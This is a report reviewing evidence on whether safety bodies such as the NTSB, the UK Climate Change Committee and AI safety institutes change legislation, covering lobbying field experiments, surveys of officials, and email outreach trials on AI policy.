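# Evidence on whether expert advocacy by safety bodies changes technology legislation

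## What safety bodies do and how influence on a law can be measured

A safety body is a public or private organisation that assesses a technology's dangers and recommends precautions. The United States has had a transport accident board since 1967, and several governments have set up institutes to test artificial intelligence since 2023. Campaign groups do similar work from outside government. Some safety bodies advise legislators by giving them facts or setting out options. Others advocate by urging legislators to adopt a particular measure, and many do both. Almost none can make law themselves, so they can affect it only by influencing the people who do.

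Whether safety bodies have much effect on legislation is hard to establish. If a body recommends automatic brakes for lorries and a legislature requires them two years later, the body will probably claim the law as a success. But insurers may have wanted the same thing, a bad crash may have received heavy press coverage, or the minister may have decided before the recommendation arrived. Influence is the difference between what legislators did and what they would have done without the body's work. Researchers call what they would have done the counterfactual, and most of the difficulty in measuring influence arises because nobody can observe it.

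### Four kinds of body

Britain's Climate Change Committee is a statutory adviser created by the *Climate Change Act 2008*, which also sets its duties. The Committee must advise ministers on each carbon budget (a cap on national emissions over a five-year period), give its reasons and publish the advice. It must also report to Parliament every year on progress, and the minister must answer the points it raises, normally by 15 October. Ministers can also ask it for advice on particular topics. They can direct the Committee in several ways, but they cannot dictate the content of its advice. The Committee cannot set a carbon budget itself, and its main power is to oblige the government to reply in public.

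The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States determines the probable cause of transport accidents and recommends changes to regulators, companies and others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, it has no authority to make anyone carry out those changes. The Department of Transportation and its agencies are responsible for regulation. If a regulator declines to make a change, the board must often rely on Congress to require it by law.

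An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, describes the British, American and Japanese institutes of 2024 as technical organisations with no regulatory powers that work on research, standards and cooperation. They reach legislators mostly indirectly, by publishing tests and guidelines that lawmakers may or may not use. Iyer (2024) notes in *From Safety to Innovation* that being part of government helps them get access to companies' models. But they need good relations with the companies they test, and critics worry about their independence.

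Campaign groups have no official standing and get meetings by asking for them. In a small but well-documented case, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*) worked with a disabled veteran in a Southern US state who led a fundraising group for veterans, attended committee and caucus meetings, and briefed legislators in their offices. He lobbied on veterans' benefits rather than technology, but safety campaigners use the same method. Groups can also influence legislators indirectly, by stirring up public opinion or helping to elect sympathetic candidates.

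### Where advice can enter a bill

The lorry-brake law would begin with lorry brakes getting onto the agenda, the short list of problems legislators are paying attention to. A safety body can help put them there with a report, a hearing or a press campaign. This is called agenda-setting, and it can succeed completely even if no law follows.

In Britain, the government's own lawyers usually then draft the bill. In American legislatures, members' staff more often do this, sometimes working from text that outsiders supply. A definition or a weight threshold is easy to change at this point, so a body with technical knowledge has a clear opportunity to influence the text. In many US legislatures, members can next sign the bill as cosponsors, which formally and publicly shows their support for a measure that someone else introduced. Advocates collect these signatures to show that a coalition exists.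 A committee examines the bill, hears witnesses and may rewrite it, and the committee's chair can often block it by not acting on it. The full chamber then votes. In the US, the president or a governor signs or vetoes the bill, while in Britain royal assent is a formality. After that, a regulator usually has to write detailed rules. A safety body can advise on those too, or report years later if they are not being followed.

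Findings about influence can depend on which stage of lawmaking a researcher studies. Camp and colleagues ran their experiments when the content of the bills was largely final, and they suggest that outsiders may matter more earlier, in setting the agenda, winning over gatekeepers, drafting provisions or amending a bill in committee. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, the political scientist Dür (2008) gives the example of a European proposal that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had already shaped the text before it was published. An observer might wrongly conclude that the groups were ineffective.

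### Three uses of expertise

A legislator who has a safety body's report may use it in several ways. Carol Weiss, who spent decades studying how officials use research, distinguished seven uses in a 1979 paper. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises all seven, but three matter most for legislation.

Legislators may use expertise to make a decision. For example, if they have not settled whether the brake rule should start at 3.5 tonnes or 12, they may read the crash tests and then choose. Weiss thought this was uncommon because it requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, clear findings that reach them at the right moment, and no strong opposing political interest. She called this an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" and thought that the decisions research did affect directly were usually narrow and low-level.

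Expertise may instead change how people understand a problem. Legislators who had blamed crashes on careless drivers may start to blame vehicle design, and over some years different laws come to seem natural. Weiss called this enlightenment. *Evaluation's Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare's class notes from a talk she gave, gives an example of how slow it can be. Police officers in most American school districts taught a programme called DARE, meant to keep children off drugs. Evaluations found that it made no difference to later drug use, but schools carried on with it. About eight years after the first evaluation, many of the districts in Weiss's study were cutting back. She attributed this partly to enlightenment and partly to teenage drug use no longer looking like a crisis. Working out how much each contributed raises the counterfactual problem again.

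Legislators may also use expertise to justify a decision they have already made. According to Weiss, this is the most common use among politicians, and enlightenment is rarer in legislatures than in the bureaucracy because members read little and learn mostly by talking. A body whose report serves only as justification has not influenced the legislator who cites it, but it might still influence less decided colleagues who hear the citation.

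The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use* reports interviews with 123 state legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin, who often said they used research to earn colleagues' trust, educate other people and ask better questions. These uses need not involve a particular bill. Politicians have reason to present themselves as studious, but these self-reported accounts suggest that looking only at finished laws will miss some real effects.

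### Policy windows and focusing events

Timing complicates matters further. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that the problems competing for attention, the solutions specialists have worked out, and the politics (who holds office and what they think the public wants) develop more or less separately. Occasionally the three line up and a "policy window" opens. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe "policy entrepreneurs", who spend time and money connecting their favoured solution to whatever problem has come up. They need to have the solution ready because attention often moves on before anyone can work one out from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows close before anybody has used them.

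A focusing event is a sudden accident or scandal that draws public and political attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly in 1997. Under his definition, the event must be sudden, relatively rare and harmful (or a sign of harm to come), its harms must fall on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at virtually the same time. A standard example is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) describe how the spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. They also stress that disasters often change nothing. School shootings dominate the political agenda but seldom produce new law, single events tend not to create an opportunity for new policy, and some laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes.

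Focusing events, such as disasters, make influence harder to measure. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that they can mobilise interest groups as well as change the agenda. Advocacy and legislation therefore both increase after a disaster, and would do so even if the advocacy had no effect, so a study can overestimate a safety body's influence. It is just as easy to underestimate it. If a body is ignored for nine years and then supplies the text of a law in the tenth, when a crash creates an opportunity to legislate, a study of only the first nine years would record a failure.

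### Estimating the counterfactual

The cleanest way to avoid these problems is a field experiment, in which researchers randomly choose which legislators hear from the safety body during their ordinary work.

Take an invented chamber of 200 members. A lottery assigns 100 of them to a briefing on a bill and leaves the other 100 alone. Of the unbriefed legislators, 16% sign the bill as cosponsors. Of the briefed legislators, 20% do. Since the lottery makes the groups alike on average, the 16% stands in for what the briefed legislators would have done anyway, and the estimated effect is 20 − 16 = 4 percentage points. An advocate who counted signatures among the people she met would claim 20 successes. The experiment credits her with four. (A press release might call the same result a 25% increase, since 4 is a quarter of 16, so it is worth checking which kind of percentage a study reports.)

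Some legislators cancel their briefings. Researchers usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference made by being assigned to a treatment, whether or not it was received. If only 80 of the 100 briefings took place, this effect would still be 4 points. The effect on those who were briefed would be 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 points, assuming that a cancelled meeting changes nobody's mind. Dropping the cancellations from the briefed group would be a mistake, because legislators who keep their appointments may already be friendlier to the bill.

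A gap of four points is also hard to distinguish from chance in a chamber this size. With 100 people in each group, the gap's standard error, the usual measure of how far chance alone might move it, is about 5.4 points. A 4-point gap would exceed the conventional margin of error only with roughly 700 legislators per group, and no American state has that many. Researchers get more data by testing several bills on each legislator, but chance can still skew the results. In one experiment by Camp and colleagues, legislators assigned to a briefing from a legislative staffer supported bills over 10 points more often than the control group. By chance, the staffer briefings had disproportionately covered two bills that were popular anyway. After the researchers adjusted for differences between bills, the estimate was 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1.

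Researchers can't randomly assign climate committees to countries, so for most safety bodies they have to judge what the government would have done without the body's advice. Suppose a government accepts 50 of a body's 100 recommendations but would have adopted 40 of them anyway. The body has changed 10 decisions, a fifth of what its acceptance rate suggests. Suppose a bolder body gets only 15 of 100 accepted, of which the government would have adopted 2 anyway. It has changed 13 decisions, so it has had more influence despite its lower acceptance rate. A body can always improve its rate by recommending what ministers already plan to do. The public record shows how many recommendations a government accepted but not how many it would have adopted anyway, and any estimate of influence depends on both.

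Dür reviews three ways of measuring influence. Process-tracing follows a decision step by step through documents and interviews. It tends to understate influence, because private conversations leave no record and the researcher may take a lack of evidence to mean that a group had no influence. Asking participants or observers who was influential is simple, but it measures reputation, and the people asked often have reasons to exaggerate or downplay influence. Comparing what a group wanted with what it got, known as preference attainment, tends to overstate influence, because it can credit the group with outcomes that would have happened anyway. One check is to look at groups that did not lobby. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) does this with a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities, some of whose organisations hardly lobby.

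### What the common measures miss

Clicks are the easiest response to count. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy and recorded which ones clicked a link or signed up for a webinar. The researchers could randomise the messages, and the sample was large enough to detect small effects. But a click may well come from an aide, and it shows interest at most, not how the legislator will vote.

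One measure of influence is how often legislators themselves mention an advisory body in debate. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, collected every mention of the Climate Change Committee in the UK Parliament from 2008 to 2018. They found little evidence that politicians cited it mainly to justify choices they had already made. Mentions are a fair measure of what is on the agenda but a weak measure of legislative change. An opposition member who quotes the Committee against the government adds to the count whether or not the government changes its position, and advice that a minister follows without saying so may not be counted at all.

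Accepted recommendations are a closer measure of influence on decisions, but the acceptance rate depends heavily on which recommendations are counted. For the same Committee, the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* gives a rate of 23% across all recommendations from 2009 to 2020, while the Institute for Government wrote in 2024 that the government had always accepted the Committee's advice on carbon budgets. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* gives 82% as the share of recommendations carried out, counting only the roughly 12,700 that the board has closed. The share is about 67% of the more than 15,500 it has issued, though some of those still open may yet be carried out. Many of these recommendations were also for something other than a law.

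Cosponsorship is public, dated and attached to a named person, which makes it well suited to experiments. It also takes legislators little effort. In the Niskanen Center's podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes a bill he briefed legislators on. The state's college scholarship stopped after a set number of credits, and students training as military officers reached the limit early because of their extra classes. The bill would have exempted those classes. It was pro-military and pro-student, but it failed because it cost money, perhaps about half a million dollars, and more cosponsors would not have solved that problem.

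Most people who ask whether a body changed the law are asking about the enacted text. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) similarly defines success as one idea among several competitors becoming official policy. A researcher can compare the statute with the body's proposal to see which clauses survived. The comparison cannot show who put them there, and it misses cases where a body prevented a change. If a bill would abolish the brake rule and a safety body persuades the committee against it, the statute stays the same. The text also doesn't show whether any lorry has the brakes.

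## Experiments on whether briefings change legislators' positions

In early 2015 Adam Zelizer, a doctoral student, became an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus of a Southern state legislature to run an experiment. The caucus, an informal group of legislators from both parties with a shared interest, had no formal power over bills. Zelizer briefed legislators on bills chosen by lottery, and more of them signed those bills. Over the next three years he and two colleagues worked with lobbyists who passed on similar material, which made no detectable difference. Legislators may well care more about who briefs them than about what they hear, but the experiments support this less firmly than their headline numbers suggest.

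### The caucus briefings

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) covers 76 of the lower house's 99 members and 16 bills, nearly all of that session's veterans' legislation. The lottery assigned each legislator four of the bills. Zelizer met the legislators one at a time and went through a one-page report on each assigned bill, covering current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. He told them that the caucus had endorsed none of the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted. Each legislator is in both the briefed and unbriefed groups, which contain 304 and 912 pairs of legislator and bill.

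Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1% of the bills he had not, a gap of 5.4 percentage points (standard error 2.2). Adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators gives a gap of 5.0 points (standard error 1.7), so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is an increase of more than 60% over the 8.1% baseline. In his Niskanen Center interview, Zelizer said that for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill, one more will sign it.

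Zelizer found almost the same effect for bills that reached the floor (5.8 points) as for those that did not (5.2). If the briefings had only alerted legislators to bills they would otherwise have missed, the effect should have been weaker for bills that reached the floor, because members voting on a bill presumably know it exists. The similarity is decent evidence that the briefings' content mattered, though only six of the 16 bills reached the floor.

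One of those six bills had a drafting error serious enough to draw powerful opponents, and Zelizer's briefings on the bill were critical. Of the legislators he had not briefed on it, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Both figures were about 16 points lower among those he had briefed. The standard errors are large (12 points for cosponsorship and 9 for the vote), and Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact. He finds the result reassuring, since it suggests that legislators care about a bill's quality. It is only partly reassuring because the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some of the briefed legislators seem to have held back over a flaw that was no longer there.

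The briefings mostly moved legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer scored each legislator by how often they had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. A briefing made little difference at low scores, but at the average score, briefed legislators signed 10.7% of the time, compared with 5.1% for unbriefed ones. When he used scores from the previous session, which the briefings could not have affected, he found a pattern in the same direction, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

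Conditions in this legislature also favoured the briefer, because a one-page report had very little competition. None of the 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. The legislature had also abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier, after which the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%.

Zelizer repeated the briefings in 2016, partly to see whether information spread between legislators who shared an office suite. Pooling the two years, he estimated that a briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points for the legislator who received it and by 3.5 points for an unbriefed officemate. If that is right, counting only the briefed legislators understates a briefing's effect. But the estimate for officemates was zero in the first year, so the spillover comes from the second. The spillover also appeared only for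 bills that reached the floor, which would make sense if legislators ask each other for advice only when they have to vote.

### The same information from lobbyists

The 2016 briefings were also the first of four experiments by Camp and colleagues. In this experiment, the lottery assigned some legislators to be briefed by Zelizer and others by the disabled veteran who lobbied on veterans' benefits. Both men had the same research on the same 16 bills.

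The other three experiments concerned higher education and took place in a Northern state with a full-time, well-paid legislature. In the first, a private college's in-house lobbyist emailed legislators a one-page research report on either student aid or building grants, both items in the state budget. In the second, a year later, he did the same but also sent the report by post. In the third, the president of a trade association of colleges emailed legislators about student aid. Legislators cannot cosponsor individual budget items, so the researchers counted those who tweeted their support.

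| Experiment | Who briefed | Sample | Public act | Support without briefing | Support with briefing | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. South, March 2016 | Citizen advocate | 81 legislators, 16 bills | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 1. South, March 2016 | Caucus staffer | 81 legislators, 16 bills | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 (3.1) |
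| 2. North, May 2016 | College lobbyist | 210 legislators, 2 budget items | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 3. North, January 2017 | College lobbyist | 206 legislators, 2 budget items | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| 4. North, March 2018 | Trade association president | 196 legislators, 1 budget item | Tweet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

By chance, the staffer's briefings covered the two popular bills too often, and adjusting for this removes more than half of his raw lead of 10.4 points. Suppose, for illustration, that 14 of the 16 bills each have the support of 10% of legislators and the other two each have 60%. Average support is then about 16%. The two popular bills should make up an eighth of the briefings, but if they make up a quarter by chance, support among the briefed pairs will be 22.5% even if the briefings have no effect. The adjustment avoids this by comparing briefed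 and unbriefed legislators on the same bill.

The remaining effect is 4.0 points, with a plausible range of about −2 to 10, so it is not statistically significant on its own. It is somewhat credible mainly because it is close to the 2015 result, which came from the same chamber and the same briefer.

### Does the messenger matter more than the information?

Camp and colleagues think their results show that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists, and that nonpartisan staff may be more credible. Because the staffer persuaded legislators with the same research the advocate had used, they reason that the advocate's failure can't be explained by useless research or by cosponsorship being the wrong measure.

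This argument depends on the staffer and the advocate having different effects, and it is not clear that they do. The gap between their adjusted effects is 5.2 points. If the two estimates are treated as independent, which is roughly right, the gap's standard error is about 3.7 points, so the true gap could be anything from slightly negative to about 12 points. The counts are also small. The advocate's legislators signed 13 times out of a possible 96, compared with about 16 times at the control group's rate.

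The estimate of the advocate's own effect is more informative because its plausible range stops at about 3 points, which excludes an effect as large as the one Zelizer found in 2015. But Zelizer also analysed the 2016 briefings in his dissertation, using a somewhat different sample and method, and estimated the advocate's effect at 0.7 points with a standard error of 3.6. An effect of 5 points is well within the plausible range of that estimate.

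Even a clear gap would be a gap between two men, one of whom had designed the study and was in his second year of giving these briefings. In the Niskanen Center interview, Zelizer says he did not watch the advocate's meetings and does not know whether the advocate stuck to the material or even discussed the right bills, though the advocate reported meeting 22 of his 24 legislators and covering every bill. Zelizer urges caution about the comparison and originally left it in an appendix.

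The Northern experiments involved professional lobbyists, but their weakness is that hardly any legislators tweeted. The second and third experiments together recorded 21 expressions of support, 13 without the research report and 8 with it. Everyone in both also received an email asking for a tweet, so these experiments tested the effect of adding the report to a request, not the overall effect of the lobbyist's contact. In the fourth, the control group heard nothing from the association's president, but no one in either group tweeted, which is the only reason the table shows a standard error of zero. If the email had made 2% of legislators tweet, an experiment with 96 recipients could easily have missed it.

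Tweets may also be the wrong outcome to measure. One legislator replied that he was on board and was talking to the chair of the higher education committee. A lobbyist would be delighted with that reply, but a count of tweets would miss it. The college lobbyist also insisted on contacting a handful of party leaders himself regardless of the lottery's result, so the researchers had to leave them out. The fourth experiment excluded chamber leaders and the holders of key committee posts. The Northern results therefore largely omit the legislators with the most control over a bill's progress.

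All the lobbyists had existing relationships in the legislatures where they worked. This is a reason to expect them to do well, as Camp and colleagues argue, but it could equally explain why they did badly. Legislators who have known a college's lobbyist for years can guess his views on student aid, and anyone he was going to persuade may already agree with him. The experiments measure the effect of one more message, which could be zero even if the relationship as a whole matters a lot.

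Low stakes are a less convincing explanation for the advocate's weaker result. The veterans' bills were popular, and nine of the 16 became law, but an easy cause should have helped the advocate as much as the staffer. However, the low stakes limit how far the staffer's success generalises.

Other experiments offer some evidence that the messenger matters. In one by Yan, described by Camp and colleagues, a phone call from an interest group made state legislators no more likely to support its bill, while calls from constituents may have persuaded some. In another, by Grose and colleagues, lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner. In the interview, Zelizer cites trials in New Hampshire and Michigan in which contact from voters made legislators 10 to 15 points more likely to vote for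 a bill, perhaps three times the effect of his briefings.

In these experiments, though, it is hard to separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the information. A legislator who gets a call from a voter learns that voters care about the bill, which a research report does not show. A call from a lobbyist may show that the lobbyist is worried about losing. Separating the two effects would require many messengers of each kind delivering the same text, and the first of Camp and colleagues' experiments had only one of each. Trusted staff can probably persuade some legislators to sign, but the three lobbyists tested here could not do so by sending or presenting research late in the legislative process.

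### Lobbying as help for allies

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists usually aim to help legislators who already agree with them, not to change minds. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, a pattern researchers had noticed since at least the 1960s. The pattern would seem wasteful if the aim were to persuade or to buy votes. Getting anything through a legislature takes work, and legislators have many causes and few staff. A lobbyist who specialises in one subject can do some of that work for them, such as writing a speech, drafting an amendment or finding out who is likely to vote no.

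They explain this with the economics of a household budget. Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours to spend this month and gives a fifth of them to road safety. A lobbyist writes a road safety speech that would have taken the staff 10 hours. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours, and if its priorities stay the same, road safety gets 22 of them. The lobbyist's help has added only two hours to road safety, and the other eight go to other issues. If she had helped an office that devotes four-fifths of its time to road safety, she would have added eight. The theory therefore predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most.

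According to Hall and Deardorff, the help is in practice closer to a matching grant. A lobbyist cannot move an amendment herself, so someone in the office has to work with her. If she contributes an hour for every hour the staff put in, 20 hours of the office's time produce 40 hours of work on road safety. Because an hour of staff time now produces twice as much work on road safety, but no more on other subjects, the legislator may well decide to spend more time on it.

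Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that lobbyists will avoid opponents and seldom approach undecided legislators, and that their help will make allies work harder but have little effect on other legislators. Lobbyists should also favour legislators who can get the most done, such as committee leaders. Groups with no money or voters to offer should still get meetings if their research is useful, which is encouraging for safety bodies, since few have either. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes persuade people, but think the conditions for it are relatively uncommon.

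On this view, the college experiments tested lobbying under close to the worst conditions. A lottery assigned the lobbyists to legislators they might never have chosen and kept them from testing their effect on the leaders they most wanted to reach. The outcome measured was a tweet, which takes so little work that a lobbyist's help adds little. Finding no effect under those conditions is weak evidence of what lobbyists achieve when they can choose whom to help and how.

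The first experiment fits the theory less well. Many legislators liked veterans' bills, and the advocate was offering them free research. The theory doesn't obviously explain why the same page should be useful from a staffer and useless from him, at least to a legislator who already shares the goal. Zelizer's finding that like-minded legislators moved most does fit, but theories of persuasion also predict it, because people find information more believable when it comes from someone who shares their goals. Counting speeches, amendments and hours of staff time would help to distinguish the theories, but the experiments here counted signatures and tweets.

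### What officials tell a survey

Surveys give a more positive picture of how politicians respond to experts. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) presented local and state policy makers across the United States with established expert findings on needle exchanges, genetically modified organisms and rent control. He chose these issues so that the evidence would suit Republicans on some and Democrats on others. He compared officials who saw the findings with officials who did not, and also tracked changes in the same officials' answers. Their beliefs and policy preferences both moved towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

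Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's code and reproduced his results almost perfectly in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*. Such checks are useful because coding errors can hide an effect, as Zelizer says happened in his first analysis of the 2015 data.

Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a newer survey experiment with a similar result. Bergan, Amakoh and two colleagues showed 232 elected local officials either strong or weak evidence on policies such as cash assistance and stand-your-ground laws. The strong evidence came from several large studies, and the weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. This matters for safety bodies because it suggests that officials can tell good evidence from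 bad.

But a survey answer is much weaker evidence than a public act. Officials answer moments after reading one side's best material, and they may guess what the researcher wants. The answer is private, so party leaders don't see it and opponents can't quote it at the next election, and it commits no public money. An official can accept that a policy works and still vote against it because voters oppose it strongly or there is no money left. A cosponsor has at least taken a side in public. The officials who answer may also be unusual. Among the state legislators in Lee's sample, Donald Trump's share of the district vote was 39%, compared with 51% in the median district.

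Lee and the newer survey therefore make it less likely that safety bodies fail because politicians refuse to believe unwelcome facts, but they don't show whether experts change law. A briefing may instead fail because legislators believe it but see too many drawbacks in acting on it.

### From positions to the fate of bills

Changing a legislator's position is only one way to affect a bill. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) examined what happened to bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. These states require organised interests to disclose which bills they lobby on and which side they take, so the study could include the many bills that die early, which most studies leave out. Lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, and opposition was the strongest predictor. Lobbying was strongly related to which bills reached the agenda, but it did not seem to work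 by winning votes on the committees that considered them.

This fits well with the failure of the four lobbying experiments. If lobbyists influence legislation by getting bills onto the agenda or keeping them off it, asking 200 legislators to endorse a nearly finished measure is a poor way to detect that influence.

However, the study is not an experiment, and organised interests choose which bills to support or oppose. If groups like to be seen backing winners, their support would predict success without causing it. A simple comparison could overstate the effect of opposition if groups target bills that are already in trouble, or understate it if they save their effort for bills that look likely to pass. Butler and Miller can show that lobbying and agendas are associated, which is more than most studies have managed, but they cannot show how many bills would have had a different outcome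 without lobbying.

### What carries over to AI

None of the bills in these experiments concerned AI, so applying the results to AI safety bodies takes some guesswork. The most promising parallel is that legislators lack information in both cases. A part-time state legislator with hardly any staff is unlikely to know what a testing requirement for an AI model would involve, just as Zelizer's legislators did not know how credit limits affected military students. An official institute with no declared position on the bill resembles the caucus staffer, and a campaign group resembles the advocate. If credibility works as Camp and colleagues suspect, legislators would give the same page of research more weight if it came from the institute than if it came from the campaign group.

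AI safety bodies resemble the staffer only loosely, though. Zelizer worked in the legislature for a caucus that legislators had set up themselves, and he explained things that anyone could check, such as what a bill said and what it would cost. Much of what AI safety bodies say concerns harms that have not happened yet and that experts dispute. Lee's survey used established findings, so it does not show how legislators would treat claims about such harms.

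Opposition is a bigger difference. Camp and colleagues report no lobbying on the 2016 veterans' bills outside their experiment, and the 2015 bill that drew powerful opponents did so because of a drafting error, which its sponsor soon corrected. A bill that imposes duties on AI companies is likely to face well-funded opponents however well it is drafted, and the three-state evidence suggests that lobbying is most effective when it opposes a bill. In the Niskanen Center interview, Zelizer says he would expect much smaller effects on prominent, contested issues, where legislators have already thought a lot and face pressure from their party. His five-point estimate is better treated as an upper limit for a prominent AI bill, though it may be a reasonable guess for an obscure one, such as a bill on how a state agency should keep records of the software it buys.

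A five-point increase would also add only about five cosponsors in a chamber of 99, even if every member were briefed. A safety body with a few days available might do better to draft amendments for one sympathetic committee chair, if Hall and Deardorff are right, although no experiment here tested that. It should also update legislators when the bill's text changes, because those who heard about the drafting error in 2015 were still less willing to support the bill after its sponsor had fixed it.

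## Experiments on whether outreach changes legislators' attention and the text of bills

A safety body can draft amendments for a committee chair only if the chair's office answers its email. Researchers have run experiments on thousands of state legislators to test which kinds of email get a response, and one of these experiments was about AI. A trial in Congress tested whether regular contact with researchers changes the text of offices' bills.

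### Emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff sent their AI emails in late 2021 with a non-partisan think tank, inviting state legislators to a December webinar. They randomly assigned each of the roughly 7,300 offices one of six versions. Some emails told a story about AI, others gave neutral information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The researchers also varied whether the emails presented AI as a matter of economic and technological competition or of ethics. One story was about rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

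Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks, sign-ups and attendance. They found that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative gains, so their practical size depends on how many offices respond to the control email. The table shows the resulting gains for three hypothetical control rates.

| Engaged after control email | After expert information (28% more) | After a story (34% more) | Extra offices per 1,000 emailed |
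|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 6 to 7 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 14 to 17 |
| 20% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 56 to 68 |

Unsolicited email probably belongs in the upper rows. When the same researchers later invited legislators to take a survey about AI, 129 of 7,355 (under 2%) took part. A survey takes much longer than a click, so more offices than that presumably clicked, but it would be surprising if a fifth of them did.

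Low rates would also weaken the finding that stories work as well as expert information. In the 5% row, if a third of the offices got each kind of content, stories would be ahead by 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. The experiment could not then have ruled out that one approach's gain over the bland introduction was twice the other's. Schiff and Schiff have good evidence that both approaches beat the bland introduction, but weaker evidence that they work equally well.

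Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged much more than offices in part-time ones. This is a problem for safety bodies, because the legislators who most need outside information are the hardest to reach by email. Legislators also responded more in states that had not yet passed any law on AI. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the comparison between emails, because legislators were randomly assigned to emails but not to states. Offices in well-resourced legislatures may have engaged more only because they have staff to read their mail.

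Ethical and economic framings drew equal engagement in both parties. In 2021, an advocate worried about harm apparently lost nothing by talking about harm instead of competitiveness. But the wrongful arrest had already happened, and the man arrested was named. A warning that future AI systems might resist human control asks the reader to imagine a harm that hasn't happened yet, and it may draw less engagement.

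### Stories and persuasion

Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, directly tested whether messages about childcare persuade state legislators. In late 2019 they invited 7,387 legislators to take an online survey, and they analysed 623 responses. They randomly assigned legislators to four groups. The first read a plain argument for state spending on childcare, and the second read the same argument as a story about a Denver couple struggling to find affordable care for their two children. The third read the argument plus a shortened version of the story, and the fourth read nothing.

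On a seven-point scale, legislators who read the full story supported the policies 0.27 points less than those who read nothing, a gap that chance could easily produce. They also rated themselves 0.36 points less likely to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them or ask staff for a brief, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. They agreed more with objections, such as the claim that the spending is wasteful. The story reduced Republicans' belief in the benefits of childcare more than Democrats'. The plain argument had no measurable effect.

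The paper's subtitle says that stories can undermine legislators' support, which slightly overstates the result, because support for the policies did not measurably change. Winett and colleagues also tested four outcomes, and the drop in willingness to act only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, they had predicted that the story would help, and all four outcomes moved in the opposite direction.

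The same story had raised support among the general public. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators are more sceptical because they use stories themselves to promote policies, and because most had already dealt with childcare bills. They suggest that advocates might do better to persuade constituents first, though that works only if legislators follow public opinion.

These results are compatible with those from the AI emails. A story may get a busy office to look at an unfamiliar subject without persuading a legislator who has already taken a side. Other evidence for stories also comes from clicks. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about addiction. In the first two, legislators clicked on the fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience of substance use or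 their reasons for studying it. An AI researcher could do the same by explaining in two sentences why they started working on safety. This might help them get a meeting, but the childcare result is a reason not to make an anecdote the focus of that meeting.

### Matching congressional offices with researchers

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a service that Taylor Scott helped to develop at Penn State, requires much more effort from researchers and legislative offices than an email does. Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested it on child and family policy with 96 US congressional offices in 2019, and reported the results in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021). They believe it was the first experiment to show that organised outreach can change how Congress behaves.

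The service begins with a needs assessment, in which a staff member meets a congressional aide, often in person, and asks about the legislator's existing goals and what evidence would help. The service then recruits researchers who know those subjects to a "rapid response" network and trains them in how policy is made, how to explain research to non-specialists and what the lobbying rules allow. It matches a team from the network with the office and runs the first meetings. The office can then ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, a witness for a hearing or comments on a draft bill. Researchers may suggest wording for a bill, but they do not lobby for it. The roughly 48 control offices received only research material that was already public.

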